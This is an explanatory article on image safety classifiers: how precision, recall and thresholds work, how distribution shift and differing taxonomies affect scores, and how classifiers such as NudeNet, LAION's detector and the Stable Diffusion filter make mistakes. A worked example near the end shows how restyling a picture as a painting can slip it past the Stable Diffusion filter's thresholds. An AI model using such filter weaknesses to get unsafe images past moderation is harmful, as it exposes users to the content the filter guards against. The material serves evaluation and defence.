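# Classifiers for unsafe images and how well they work on unfamiliar data

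## What image safety classifiers do and how they are measured

An image safety classifier is a model that decides whether a picture breaks a content policy, for example because it shows sexual content, violence or a hate symbol. Social networks, image generators and the builders of training datasets use these models mostly because there are too many pictures for people to look at. Users of OpenAI's tools alone create 4 billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

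Developers often publish a score for their classifier, measured on one particular set of test images. The buyer will run the classifier on other images, often under somewhat different rules. The main thing to find out about any classifier is whether it will perform as well under those conditions, and asking that question properly requires some vocabulary.

### What goes in and what comes out

Some classifiers take only an image, and what they count as unsafe depends on the labels their developers used in training. Others also accept text, so the user can write the policy into the request. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for these classifiers, tested general-purpose models with three prompts. The first asked only whether the image was safe or unsafe. The second added definitions from a taxonomy (a list of unsafe categories with their meanings). The third also told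 the model to forget its own definition and use the new one, in case its built-in criteria still affected the answer.

The simplest output is a label, safe or unsafe. The label is usually based on a score, and there is often one score per category. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation model returns an overall flag, a flag and a score for each category, and a note of whether the text or the image triggered it. Only six of its 13 categories apply to images. Hate is not one of them, so a hate symbol in a photograph has no category of its own, which a developer could easily miss. A few services add an explanation. The child-safety endpoint of the vendor BudgetPixel, for example, returns a verdict, a confidence score and a short reason. A reason helps a human reviewer, but it may not be what produced the verdict.

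A score of 0.7 doesn't always mean a 70% chance that an image belongs in a category. The documentation for Hive's *CSAM Detection*, a service for finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM), describes a classifier that gives each image scores for three classes (CSAM, pornography without children, and everything else) that add up to 1. OpenAI instead calibrated its moderation model's scores to reflect how likely the content is to match the category, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. If the calibration works, then among images like those the developer calibrated on, about 70 of every 100 with a score near 0.7 belong in the category.

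Developers decide how their product responds to the classifier's results. OpenAI suggests using them to filter content, send it to a reviewer or act against the account that submitted it. A product's policy is the set of rules for what it allows and blocks in each category. Two products can share a classifier and a taxonomy but have different policies.

### Encoders, vision-language models and fine-tuning

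An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding. One such encoder, CLIP, was trained on pairs of images and captions to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. As a result, pictures with similar content also have similar embeddings. A dedicated classifier is a small model whose only job is to flag unsafe images, and it usually consists of a small decision layer on top of an encoder like CLIP. Four of the five conventional classifiers that Qu and colleagues collected build on CLIP.

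A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It can caption a photo, read a receipt or, if prompted, judge whether an image is unsafe. Its answer may be a long sentence with no clear verdict, so Qu and colleagues trained a second, smaller language model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

Fine-tuning means training a model further, after its main training, on examples of one task. A guard model is a VLM that developers have fine-tuned to give safety verdicts. Qu and colleagues built the guard model PerspectiveVision from the open model LLaVA.

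### Four uses

Screening uploads is the most familiar use of image safety classifiers. Runway, which makes video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it checks everything its users provide against databases of known abuse images and uses a classifier to look for unknown ones.

The database check is hash matching. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of the upload, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already identified and verified. A perceptual hash still matches after someone has resized or compressed the picture. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points out that a developer needs both matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and a list of hashes, and that not every service supplies both. Hash matching finds only known images, so detecting new photographs or newly generated pictures requires a classifier.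 Hive's service always runs hash matching first and runs the classifier only when nothing matches.

To detect abuse material, platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. In November 2026 OpenAI released another classifier, along with a model card describing how the developer trained and tested it. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) announced that Coop, ROOST's free review tool, would offer the new classifier beside hash matching. An organisation gets access only if it has people who can review what the classifier flags and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

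Image generators use classifiers to check their output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a sequence of checks. A language model first checks the user's request and can refuse it. A second model, which takes both images and text, then checks the prompt and any picture the user wants to edit. The same model checks the finished image against policy before the user sees it, and blocks it if it fails. This last check runs only on images whose requests passed the earlier checks, so those images are not a representative sample of what people asked for.

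Dataset builders use classifiers to clean training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used one in *No Safe Dose* to test whether unsafe training images make a generator unsafe. They ran the guard model LlavaGuard over 7.94 million images, and it marked 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. They then trained one copy of a generator on the full set, one on the set without those 96,000 images, and others on sets with a larger share of unsafe images.

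The same experiment shows how researchers score generators. Each trained copy produced 10,000 images, from 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 meant to draw out unsafe content, and the generator's unsafety rate was the share that a classifier flagged. If LlavaGuard alone had done both the cleaning and the scoring, any kind of unsafe image it cannot recognise would have stayed in the training data and also gone uncounted in the results. So Friedrich and colleagues scored the output with three more classifiers and required all four to rank the generators in the same order. In a stricter version, they removed every training image that any of the four flagged, which was 14.7% of the pool, compared with 1.2% in the original version. The difference gives some idea of how much the label "unsafe" depends on which classifiers researchers use.

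Classifier scores can also steer an image generator. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) used a small control model to influence each picture while it was still forming. They rewarded the model for lowering a weighted average of scores from the nudity detector NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. This makes the classifier's mistakes matter more, because a picture that wrongly gets a low score earns the same reward as a harmless one.

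### Precision, recall and the threshold

Take 1,000 invented images, 100 unsafe and 900 safe, and a classifier that gives each a score between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score above which the product flags an image. Here are the counts at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
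| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 144 | 756 | 40% | 96% | 16% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 16 | 36 | 864 | 70% | 84% | 4% | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 51 | 49 | 9 | 891 | 85% | 51% | 1% | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 120 images and 84 of them are unsafe, so precision is 70%. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags, 84 out of 100, or 84%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe images that it flags, 36 out of 900, or 4%.

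People mix up precision and the false-positive rate because both get worse when the classifier flags harmless pictures. But precision is calculated over all flagged images, and the false-positive rate over all harmless ones. In this example, the false-positive rate is 4%, yet three flags in ten are wrong, and that proportion rises as unsafe images get rarer. At 4 billion images a week, nearly all of them presumably harmless, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would block close to 40 million harmless pictures.

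F1 squeezes precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. At a threshold of 0.2, the ordinary average of 40% and 96% would be 68%, but F1 is 0.56. Accuracy, the share of all images that the classifier gets right, is a poor guide here because a classifier that never flags anything would score 90% on these 1,000 images.

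Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 12 more unsafe images but also flags 108 more safe ones. Raising it to 0.8 flags 27 fewer safe images but misses 33 more unsafe ones. F1 is highest at 0.5, but it treats a missed unsafe image and a wrongly flagged safe one as equally bad, and few product teams would agree with that. A child-safety team with reviewers at hand might well choose 0.2, while the maker of a design tool whose customers leave when it blocks their work might choose 0.8. Rodriguez and colleagues want developers to publish how precision and recall trade off because organisations need those figures to decide where to put the threshold and when to bring in a human reviewer.

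Some developers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes a classifier's precision and recall across all thresholds. OpenAI reports it for every category of its moderation model, but only for text, although the model also classifies images.

All of these metrics also depend on a judgement about which images are unsafe. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) defines recall as the share of violating images that the filters caught. An image counted as violating if that was the consensus of ten judgements by an automated grader. Recall in that sense measures agreement with the grader, so it comes out too high if the grader and the filters miss the same unsafe images.

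### Three ways the test can differ from the job

Statisticians write x for the input, here an image, and y for its label, safe or unsafe. P(x) describes how often each kind of image appears, and P(y) describes the shares of safe and unsafe images. P(y|x) is the probability that a given image has a given label. It is 0 or 1 when the policy clearly determines the label, and somewhere in between when careful annotators disagree. Distribution shift means that at least one of these quantities differs between the images used to score the classifier and the images it classifies later.

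Input shift is a change in P(x) while the labelling rule stays the same. For example, a site for holiday photographs might open a section for digital art. A drawing of a stabbing breaks the rules just as a photograph of one does, but the classifier may have been trained on very few drawings. Qu and colleagues found such a shift between real and AI-generated images, which differ in quality, style and layout. Recall and the false-positive rate can each rise or fall, and the only way to find out which is to test the classifier on the new images.

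Prevalence shift is a change in P(y). A platform might first run its classifier on pictures that users have reported, a third of which break the rules, and then extend it to every upload, where one in a thousand does. If unsafe pictures look the same in both streams, and so do safe ones, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same but precision drops. The scores also become miscalibrated, so a score of 0.7 no longer means a 70% chance that the picture is unsafe. Test sets often contain far more unsafe material than real traffic. OpenAI warns that it wrote its test prompts for Images 2.5 to provoke violations, so the results do not reflect how often such prompts come up in production.

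Policy shift changes P(y|x), the probability of a label given an image. For example, OpenAI's moderation model excludes sex education from its sexual category, but the developer of an app for six-year-olds may want to block an anatomical diagram. The diagram's correct label then changes from safe to unsafe, while the classifier still gives it the same low score. Lowering the threshold enough to block it may also block many harmless images that score higher, because the scores still rank images by the old policy. A model that takes a written policy as input may be able to apply the new one.

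Researchers call test images in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training images and are labelled by the same rules. Test images are out-of-distribution when they differ from the training images in source or style (input shift), share of unsafe content (prevalence shift) or labelling rule (policy shift). A common out-of-distribution test uses an external dataset, a labelled set that other people collected for another purpose. An external dataset may well differ in all three ways at once, and so may images from a new product. A lower score on these images does not show which shift caused it, and each shift needs a different repair: more varied training images for input shift, a new threshold for prevalence shift, and new labels or a new written rule for policy shift.

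## Writing down what counts as unsafe

Somebody has to write down what a classifier should flag before buying it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a surprising result is a mistake or reflects a different definition of "unsafe". Several research teams and companies have published lists that make a good starting point, though the same category name can cover quite different things in different lists.

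### Five published taxonomies

Qu and colleagues took the 11 categories of UnsafeBench from OpenAI's 2022 content policy for its image generator DALL-E. The guard model LlavaGuard has nine categories, plus a label for images that raise no concern (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024). Google's guard model ShieldGemma 2 has three default policies (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025). SafeVision, another guard model, has ten classes, including one for safe images (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025). For OpenAI's moderation model, the table lists only the categories that accept images.

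| Subject | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard | ShieldGemma 2 | SafeVision | OpenAI's moderation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment | Hate; Harassment | Hate, Humiliation, Harassment | none | Hate | none |
| Violence, gore | Violence; Shocking | Violence, Harm or Cruelty | Violence/Gore | Violence | Violence; Graphic violence |
| Sex, nudity | Sexual | Sexual Content; Nudity | Sexually Explicit | Sexual | Sexual |
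| Self-harm | Self-Harm | Self-Harm | Dangerous Content (e.g. suicide instructions) | Self-Harm | Self-harm; Intent; Instructions |
| Crime | Illegal Activity | Criminal Planning | Dangerous Content (in part) | Crime | none |
| Weapons, drugs | Illegal Activity (drug use) | Weapons or Substance Abuse | Dangerous Content (e.g. building firearms) | Weapons, Substance Abuse | none |
| Animal cruelty | Violence | Animal Cruelty | Violence/Gore | Animal Cruelty | Violence |
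| Disasters | none | Disasters or Emergencies | none | Disasters, Emergencies | none |
| Politics | Political | none | none | Political | none |
| Conspiracies, health, spam | Deception; Health; Spam | none | none | none | none |

Some of UnsafeBench's categories have little to do with harm. The Health category includes the treatment and prevention of disease, so a photograph of a child getting vaccinated counts as unsafe, as does a picture of a ballot box under Political. OpenAI presumably wanted to keep its generator away from medicine and elections, which is a reasonable product rule but an odd definition of safety for a photo-sharing site. Deception, Political, Health and Spam account for 1,363 of the benchmark's 4,048 unsafe images, about a third. For a site that allows such pictures, the scores per category are a better guide than the overall score.

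Google's and OpenAI's lists are short. Google's earlier text-only model, described in *ShieldGemma* (2024), covered hate speech and harassment, but the image model covers neither. According to OpenAI's developer document of June 2026, its model checks images only for self-harm, sexual content and violence. It checks for hate, harassment, advice on illicit acts and sexual content involving minors only in text. The document's performance figures, which date from the model's release in September 2024, also cover only text, so buyers depend on outside tests for images. Helff and colleagues measured the model's recall at 45% and its precision at 47.5% on their own test set, but they balanced that set across LlavaGuard's categories, several of which OpenAI's model doesn't judge in images.

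Newer lists tend to be longer. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) has 15 harm labels, plus 55 finer classes that its developers used only to collect images. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) has 28 categories. A language model assigned 578 specific concepts to them, sometimes placing one concept in several categories. Rape, for example, falls under sexual content, violence and abuse. Qu and colleagues allowed only one category per image, the predominant one, and their examples put rape under Violence but "sexual violence" under Sexual. Google's policies classify rape as sexually explicit content. Two scores for "sexual" images may therefore describe different sets of pictures.

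### Rules and exceptions

The wording under a category name matters more than the name. Helff and colleagues give each category one list of what an image should not contain and another of what it can contain. In condensed form:

| LlavaGuard category | An image should not | An image can |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, Humiliation, Harassment | demean people for traits such as race or religion | teach about discrimination; discuss history |
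| Violence, Harm or Cruelty | show people planning or committing violence; encourage it | teach about violence; discuss history |
| Sexual Content | be sexually explicit | cover sex education; show non-explicit affection |
| Nudity | show genitalia or exposed breasts | show other artistic nudity; teach about the body |
| Criminal Planning | show people planning or committing crimes; condone crime | explain how crimes happen, without a usable plan |
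| Weapons or Substance Abuse | show illegal weapons to promote violence; show illegal drug use; promote alcohol, tobacco or cannabis | show weapons in legal, safe use; give facts about legal drugs |
| Self-Harm | encourage, romanticise or condone self-harm | inform about it; point to help |
| Animal Cruelty | show explicit cruelty; encourage it | give general information |
| Disasters or Emergencies | show people who died or came to harm; exploit suffering | report the news respectfully; teach |

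In SafeVision's policy, Xu and colleagues define weapons and substance abuse much more broadly, to include any image containing knives, guns, alcohol or cigarettes. LlavaGuard's policy allows a picture of a hunter with a rifle, but SafeVision's forbids it and, read literally, also forbids a picture of a chef with a knife. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard over ImageNet, a standard training set of 1.3 million pictures, it put about 36,000 in the weapons and substances category but rated only 11,000 of them as violations. Most of the other 25,000 would presumably be unsafe under SafeVision's wording.

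Definitions also differ in how much they leave to opinion. Google's policy forbids violence that is "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous", and reasonable people can disagree about what is gratuitous. The graphic-media rule in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) lists things a person can check for, such as gunshot wounds, lost limbs, major wounds that are still bleeding, and extreme nosebleeds.

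### Translating one taxonomy into another

The buyer's list of what counts as unsafe will rarely match the classifier's, so someone has to work out which categories correspond. Before Qu and colleagues could score eight classifiers, they had to read each one's documentation and look at its training data to decide which of their own 11 categories it covered.

Most nudity detectors were easy to match to the categories, but Q16 was harder. It is a small classifier trained on pictures that people had rated for morality, and its only two classes are morally positive and morally negative. Qu and colleagues looked up what "morally negative" meant in the training data, found concepts such as harm, inequality and degradation, and matched these to all of their categories except Sexual and Spam. Q16 therefore has a score for Health (an F1 of 0.50), although few people would consider a health subject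 such as vaccination immoral. For the VLMs, Qu and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's GPT-4V covered all 11 categories because OpenAI had written the taxonomy, and that two open models covered the same 11 because GPT-4V had generated some of their training data.

A classifier may score low on violent pictures because it wasn't meant to detect them or because it detects them badly. Qu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by putting a dash in their results wherever a classifier didn't cover a category, but not all papers do this. Helff and colleagues report that two "not safe for work" filters scored 50.4% and 51.2% on their test set. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe images that a classifier flags and the share of safe images that it passes. A filter that never flags anything scores 50%. These two filters look for nudity and pornography and passed nearly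 everything else, so their scores don't show how well they detect nudity. Xu and colleagues likewise report accuracies of 0.000 for the nudity detector NudeNet on datasets of weapons, cigarettes and violence.

Some classifiers cover hate badly. In UnsafeBench's hate category, GPT-4V, now an old model, missed 14% of the unsafe images but flagged 43% of the safe ones. Q16 missed 31% and flagged 17%. Both labeled the same 58 hateful images safe, including some that showed swastika tattoos or the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature.

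A buyer can tell the two failures apart by comparing recall with the false-positive rate for each category. If a classifier's scores contain no information about a category, the two rates are about equal at any threshold. Lowering the threshold then blocks harmless images about as often as unsafe ones, so the buyer needs a second classifier. Q16's recall on hate was 69%, far above its false-positive rate of 17%, so it does detect some hateful images, and a new threshold or more training might help.

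A classifier sometimes scores poorly because its definition of unsafe differs from the one it is tested against. Xu and colleagues found that LlavaGuard scored 0.000 on one dataset of people hanging themselves and another of weapons, which they attributed to categories the model had never seen. But LlavaGuard's taxonomy has a category for each. Its policy doesn't forbid all pictures of weapons, though, and its self-harm rule covers encouraging self-harm, not depicting it. Xu and colleagues gave the model their own definitions in the prompt, but it may have kept applying those it learned in training.

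*Going PLACES* (2026), in which people in the Global South tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures, shows a similar mismatch. The participants labelled the harm in each picture, and their categories agreed poorly with ShieldGemma 2's. The model did worst on pictures that participants had labelled sexually explicit. One possible reason is that Google's policy covers only explicit or graphic sexual acts, while the participants may have used the label for milder images.

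The most reliable way to translate labels between policies is to have people relabel the images under the new policy. Zeng and colleagues did this with UnsafeBench's test images for sex, violence and self-harm. So few of the images broke Google's rules on violence and dangerous content that, for those two policies, the team dropped F1 and compared classifiers mainly by how many safe images they passed.

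### How far people agree

People label images differently even when they follow the same policy. For UnsafeBench, two authors independently marked each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable (N/A). When they disagreed, a third author joined in and the majority decided. N/A was mainly for images that nobody could judge, such as blurry ones. The authors gave this label to 2,786 of the 12,932 images and left those out of the benchmark. They marked 29% of the AI-generated images as N/A, compared with 13% of the real ones.

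Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47, which statisticians conventionally call moderate. Kappa compares the agreement between annotators with what chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same label, and Pₑ is the share expected if they had assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. UnsafeBench's final labels are 47% safe, 31% unsafe and 22% N/A. If the individual annotators used the labels about that often, Pₑ is 0.47² + 0.31² + 0.22², or about 0.37. A kappa of 0.47 then means two annotators agreed on about two images in three.

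The correction for chance matters most when unsafe images are rare. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful pictures of human-like animal characters, reports that the first two annotators agreed on 96% of images, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.56. These figures imply that the annotators called only about 5% of images hateful, so two people labelling at random at that rate would have agreed 91% of the time. They also imply that the first two annotators disagreed about roughly half of the images that ended up with a hateful label.

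Disagreement limits the score a classifier can reach, because the test labels contain the annotators' mistakes. For a rough estimate of the limit, suppose there are two equally common labels and each annotator picks the correct one with probability a, independently of the others. Then κ = (2a − 1)², so a is about 0.84 when kappa is 0.47. The majority of three such annotators is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or about 93%. A classifier that never made a mistake would therefore appear to get about 7% of the images wrong. A fourth annotator, as good as the other three, would match the majority label only about 80% of the time.

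The true limit for UnsafeBench could be higher or lower than 93%. Qu and colleagues calculated kappa on all the images, and people may agree more once the N/A images are removed. *DiSCO* (2026), for instance, reported a kappa of 0.74 after setting aside 52 of 562 images that at least one annotator was unsure about. But annotators also tend to make the same mistakes on the same difficult images, which makes the majority label less reliable than the formula assumes. A classifier trained on the same annotators' labels can also copy their shared habits and score above the limit without being more correct.

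LlavaGuard's balanced accuracy was 90.8% on the full test set and still only 93.9% on the clear-cut images. Helff and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels account for the remaining errors. If so, the labels limit how high a classifier can score, and a difference of a point or two between classifiers at that level may be due more to the labels than to the classifiers.

Training and detailed guidelines seem to help. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark of images paired with text, used 225 experienced annotators, who first practised on 170 samples while the researchers refined the guidelines. Alpha was 0.81, and individual annotators reached an F1 of 91% against the majority label, though this is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. A buyer can do this on a small scale by having three colleagues label a few hundred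 of the company's own images under the draft policy. If they agree no better than UnsafeBench's annotators did, it is worth rewriting the policy before comparing classifiers.

Annotators sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. *Just a strange pic* (2025) examined how far fixed harm categories capture what people find unsafe, using 637 annotators chosen to be diverse. Besides ticking categories, they could write comments, which the researchers considered indispensable.

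### Art, medicine, news and symbols

Some kinds of picture cause trouble under almost any policy, so the written version should deal with them by name.

Nudity in art is the best-known case on which definitions of unsafe differ. Qu and colleagues judged images by content and intention, regardless of form, so a painted nude can be as unsafe as a photograph, though they call this an open question. LlavaGuard's policy allows artistic nudity but counts an exposed breast as visible genitalia, which rules out Botticelli's *Birth of Venus*. In one of their datasets, Xu and colleagues class sumo wrestlers as normal, as well as paintings and sculptures of exposed people. The policy in *SafeLens* (2026), a guard model for video, accepts artistic nudity and breastfeeding.

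A rule and its exception can both apply to a medical image. A clinical photograph of genitals breaks LlavaGuard's nudity rule but also fits the exception for educational content, and the policy has no rule for which takes precedence. Palaskar and colleagues count gory medical imagery as gore. OpenAI's violence category covers any depiction of physical injury, with no exception for surgery, so a hospital would need to write its own.

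LlavaGuard's policy allows a news photograph of earthquake victims only if the coverage is respectful. The same picture might be respectful in a newspaper and sensational on a page that collects gruesome images, but the classifier cannot distinguish the two uses. SafeVision's definition avoids this problem by counting every picture of a natural disaster as unsafe, even one of a flooded street with nobody in it.

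Whether a symbol is unsafe also depends on its setting. LlavaGuard's policy, for example, allows a swastika in a history lesson. Qu and colleagues had a language model write UnsafeBench's examples of hate symbols, which include the skull and crossbones. Taken literally, this would make a pirate flag a hate symbol. Xu and colleagues repeat the list in their own definition. Annotators in *AnimalFarm* rarely disagreed about explicit props such as a noose, so a policy's examples are more useful when they cover less obvious cases.

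### When the harm is in the caption

The missing context is often in the text beside the picture. Palaskar and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Neither is unsafe alone, but together they suggest an intention to self-harm. An image-only classifier must classify the rooftop the same way whatever the caption, and more training can't change that. In the notation of the previous section, P(y|x) for this image is between 0 and 1, and the best the classifier can do is choose the more common label.

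The benchmark has 8,187 image-text pairs. Each pair has three ratings, one for the image, one for the text and one for the two together, and each rating is safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, as teaching material might. Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, 17 occurred. Of the 4,222 images rated safe on their own, 2,036 belonged to pairs rated borderline or unsafe. The researchers built the pairs to produce such cases, so these figures don't show how common the cases are on a real platform.

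Vision-language models (VLMs) still misclassify many image-text pairs when they are given the text as well as the image. Palaskar and colleagues tested 17 VLMs, all from 2025 or earlier. In a closer comparison of five, the models correctly classified about 90% of pairs when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when the image and text were each safe but unsafe together. The second group is small, probably a few dozen pairs, so the exact range is uncertain. In 34% of the errors they analysed, the model had judged both the image and the text correctly on their own. The models also made the opposite mistake, treating a harmless question about a historical event as harmful because the picture beside it was unsafe.

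Checking the image and the text with two separate classifiers catches more than checking the image alone. Among the machine-made image-text pairs in *ShieldCLIP*, 30.5% combined a safe image with unsafe text, which an image filter would pass and a text filter could stop. But two separate filters would still pass the rooftop example. Text inside the picture is also a problem, and Zeng and colleagues say that harm arising from the combination of an image and the words printed on it is outside ShieldGemma 2's scope.

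Images that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested models on such sets. OpenAI's moderation model caught 16% of the unsafe sets, and GPT-5.4, a general model, caught up to 76%. Some of the moderation model's misses come from a gap in coverage rather than a failure to combine the images, because the test includes regulated goods and the model has no image category for them. A policy should therefore state whether to judge each image or the whole post, because that determines which classifiers are worth testing.

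## Small dedicated classifiers

If a policy covers only a few subjects and applies to each image on its own, a small dedicated classifier may be enough. Qu and colleagues tested five popular ones, all released by 2023. They work in four different ways, and how each one works gives a fair idea of the mistakes to expect.

| Classifier | How it decides | Training images | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
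| NudeNet | Network trained from scratch | About 160,000, including photographs and drawings | Nudity, sexual content |
| LAION NSFW detector | Small network on top of CLIP | About 242,000 from the web | Nudity, sexual content |
| MultiHeaded | Five small networks on top of CLIP | 800 generated images | Sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images |
| Stable Diffusion filter | Similarity to a fixed list of concepts | None, apart from CLIP's own | Sexual content |
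| Q16 | Similarity to two trained prompts | 1,674 photographs rated for morality | Most subjects except nudity and spam |

### NudeNet: a network trained from scratch

NudeNet is a convolutional neural network, which runs many small filters across a picture. Each filter multiplies a patch of pixels by a set of weights and adds up the results, so it responds strongly wherever the patch resembles its own pattern. The first filters respond to edges and textures. Later ones work on the output of earlier ones and respond to larger shapes. By the last layer, the network has reduced the picture x to a list of features, h(x), which it turns into a probability:

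p(unsafe | x) = sigmoid(w·h(x) + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here w·h(x) multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training from scratch adjusts the filters, the weights w and the constant b together until unsafe examples get high probabilities and safe ones get low ones.

The version of NudeNet that Qu and colleagues tested uses Xception, an existing neural network design. They report that it was trained on roughly 160,000 software-labelled images. NudeNet's developer, notAI.tech, gives the same number in its older notes for a companion tool that locates body parts, so the classifier may have been trained on a different number of images.

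NudeNet was trained on a single collection of pictures that includes pornography, suggestive pictures, hentai, ordinary drawings and neutral images, so it should recognise some drawn nudity. It had little training on oil paintings or the output of modern image generators. An unfamiliar texture can disrupt the network's early filters and, through them, all the later layers. NudeNet was also not trained to detect violence or hate.

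NudeNet has changed more than the other four. Piwheels' *nudenet* page lists releases from version 2.0.9 in February 2021 through 3.0.1 in September 2023 to 3.4.2 in July 2024. According to notAI.tech's *NudeNet* page, the current package is a detector that returns a list of body parts, and the developer is looking for someone to help maintain it. The UnsafeBench scores are for the older safe-or-unsafe classifier, so they are weak evidence of how well the current detector works.

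### LAION's detector and MultiHeaded: probes on CLIP

Linear probing keeps a pre-trained encoder as it is and trains only the final step. If z is the CLIP embedding of a picture, then:

p(unsafe | x) = sigmoid(w·z + b)

This is NudeNet's last step with z in place of h(x). In a common version of CLIP, z has 768 numbers, so training has to find only 769 numbers, the 768 weights and b. The weights define a direction in the embedding space, and the probe flags every picture whose embedding lies far enough along it.

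LAION, which collects huge sets of images and captions from the web, offers a detector of this kind. Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, published it with a separate, hand-labelled test set and a warning that people had not checked all the training labels. The detector has three layers, so unlike a linear probe, it can draw a curved boundary between safe and unsafe images. Its weights work only with the encoder they were trained on, so there are separate versions for CLIP embeddings of 768 and 512 numbers, and anyone who upgrades the encoder has to train a new probe.

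CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, including many paintings and cartoons, so a change of style should reduce accuracy less here than in NudeNet. The direction w is the weak point, because training will use any feature that separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones, whether or not it relates to nudity. If women's faces appear more often in the unsafe examples, the classifier will treat a woman's face as evidence that an image is unsafe.

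That seems to have happened to LAION's detector. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested it on 11,106 web photographs of people, all presumed safe. It flagged 18.5% of the photographs of women and 0.7% of those of men. The women were often eating, playing sports or posing for the camera. The researchers covered random parts of the pictures to see which parts affected the result. The face mattered most, in one case the face of a woman standing next to a much less dressed man. The detector made only one mistake on 11,685 pictures without people.

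Software had gathered the photographs from the web, so some of the flagged ones may actually have been explicit. But on a second, tamer set, the rates still differed, at 5.1% and 0.8%. A buyer who tested this detector only on landscapes and products would conclude that it almost never flags a harmless picture.

MultiHeaded comes from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), an earlier paper by several of the UnsafeBench researchers. It puts five small classifiers, called heads, on one CLIP encoder, so it computes the embedding once and gets five answers. Its developers had only 800 labelled images, all generated. A linear probe with 769 adjustable numbers can fit almost any labelling of 800 images perfectly, even a random one, so success on the training images is no evidence that the probe's direction is right. In UnsafeBench, MultiHeaded did better on generated images than on photographs, and the LAION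 detector did the reverse, as one would expect.

### The Stable Diffusion filter: a list of concepts

The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that needs no labelled images at all. CLIP gives pictures and text comparable embeddings, so the developers embedded a list of concepts and measured how close each picture comes to them. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

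cos(z, c) = z·c / (|z| |c|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter flags a picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

The Hugging Face (2023) code contains 17 of these concepts and three more for "special care", which explains why some papers count 17 concepts and others 20. A match with a special-care concept adds 0.01 to the scores that follow, making the 17 ordinary concepts slightly easier to trigger, but doesn't block the picture by itself. The code stores the concepts as numbers rather than words, but Qu and colleagues give "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples.

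In this invented example, each embedding has four numbers. The picture's embedding is (2, 1, 2, 0), which has length 3, and the embeddings of the three concepts also have length 3.

| Concept | Embedding | Cosine | Threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 2, 0) | 8/9 = 0.889 | 0.895 | −0.006 |
| B | (2, −1, 2, 0) | 7/9 = 0.778 | 0.800 | −0.022 |
| Special care | (2, 2, 1, 0) | 8/9 = 0.889 | 0.850 | +0.039 |

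The picture falls just short of matching A and B, so it would pass on those two alone. But it matches the special-care concept, which adds 0.01 to the other differences. This raises A to +0.004, so the filter replaces the picture with a black one.

Suppose someone turns the same scene into an oil painting, and the fourth number measures how much a picture looks like a painting. The embedding becomes (2, 1, 2, 1). Its length grows to 3.16 while its products with the concepts stay the same, so every cosine drops by about 5%. The similarity to the special-care concept falls to 0.843, which is below its threshold, and A also falls to 0.843. The painting passes, although it shows the same thing as the photograph. Real embeddings don't have a number reserved for style, but they have the same problem. A change of style can shift all the similarities at once, while the fixed thresholds suit only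 one kind of picture.

The filter is also likely to flag many harmless pictures, because nobody gave it examples of harmless things that resemble a forbidden concept. Leu and colleagues found that it flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts. The other two classifiers in their audit, LAION's detector and a convolutional network, flagged none of the pictures that showed only food. The filter also flagged 131 of the 11,685 pictures without people, and 9% of the photographs of children, many of them babies in nappies. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which introduced a method for making Stable Diffusion safer, rejected the filter as a way to judge images because of its false positives.
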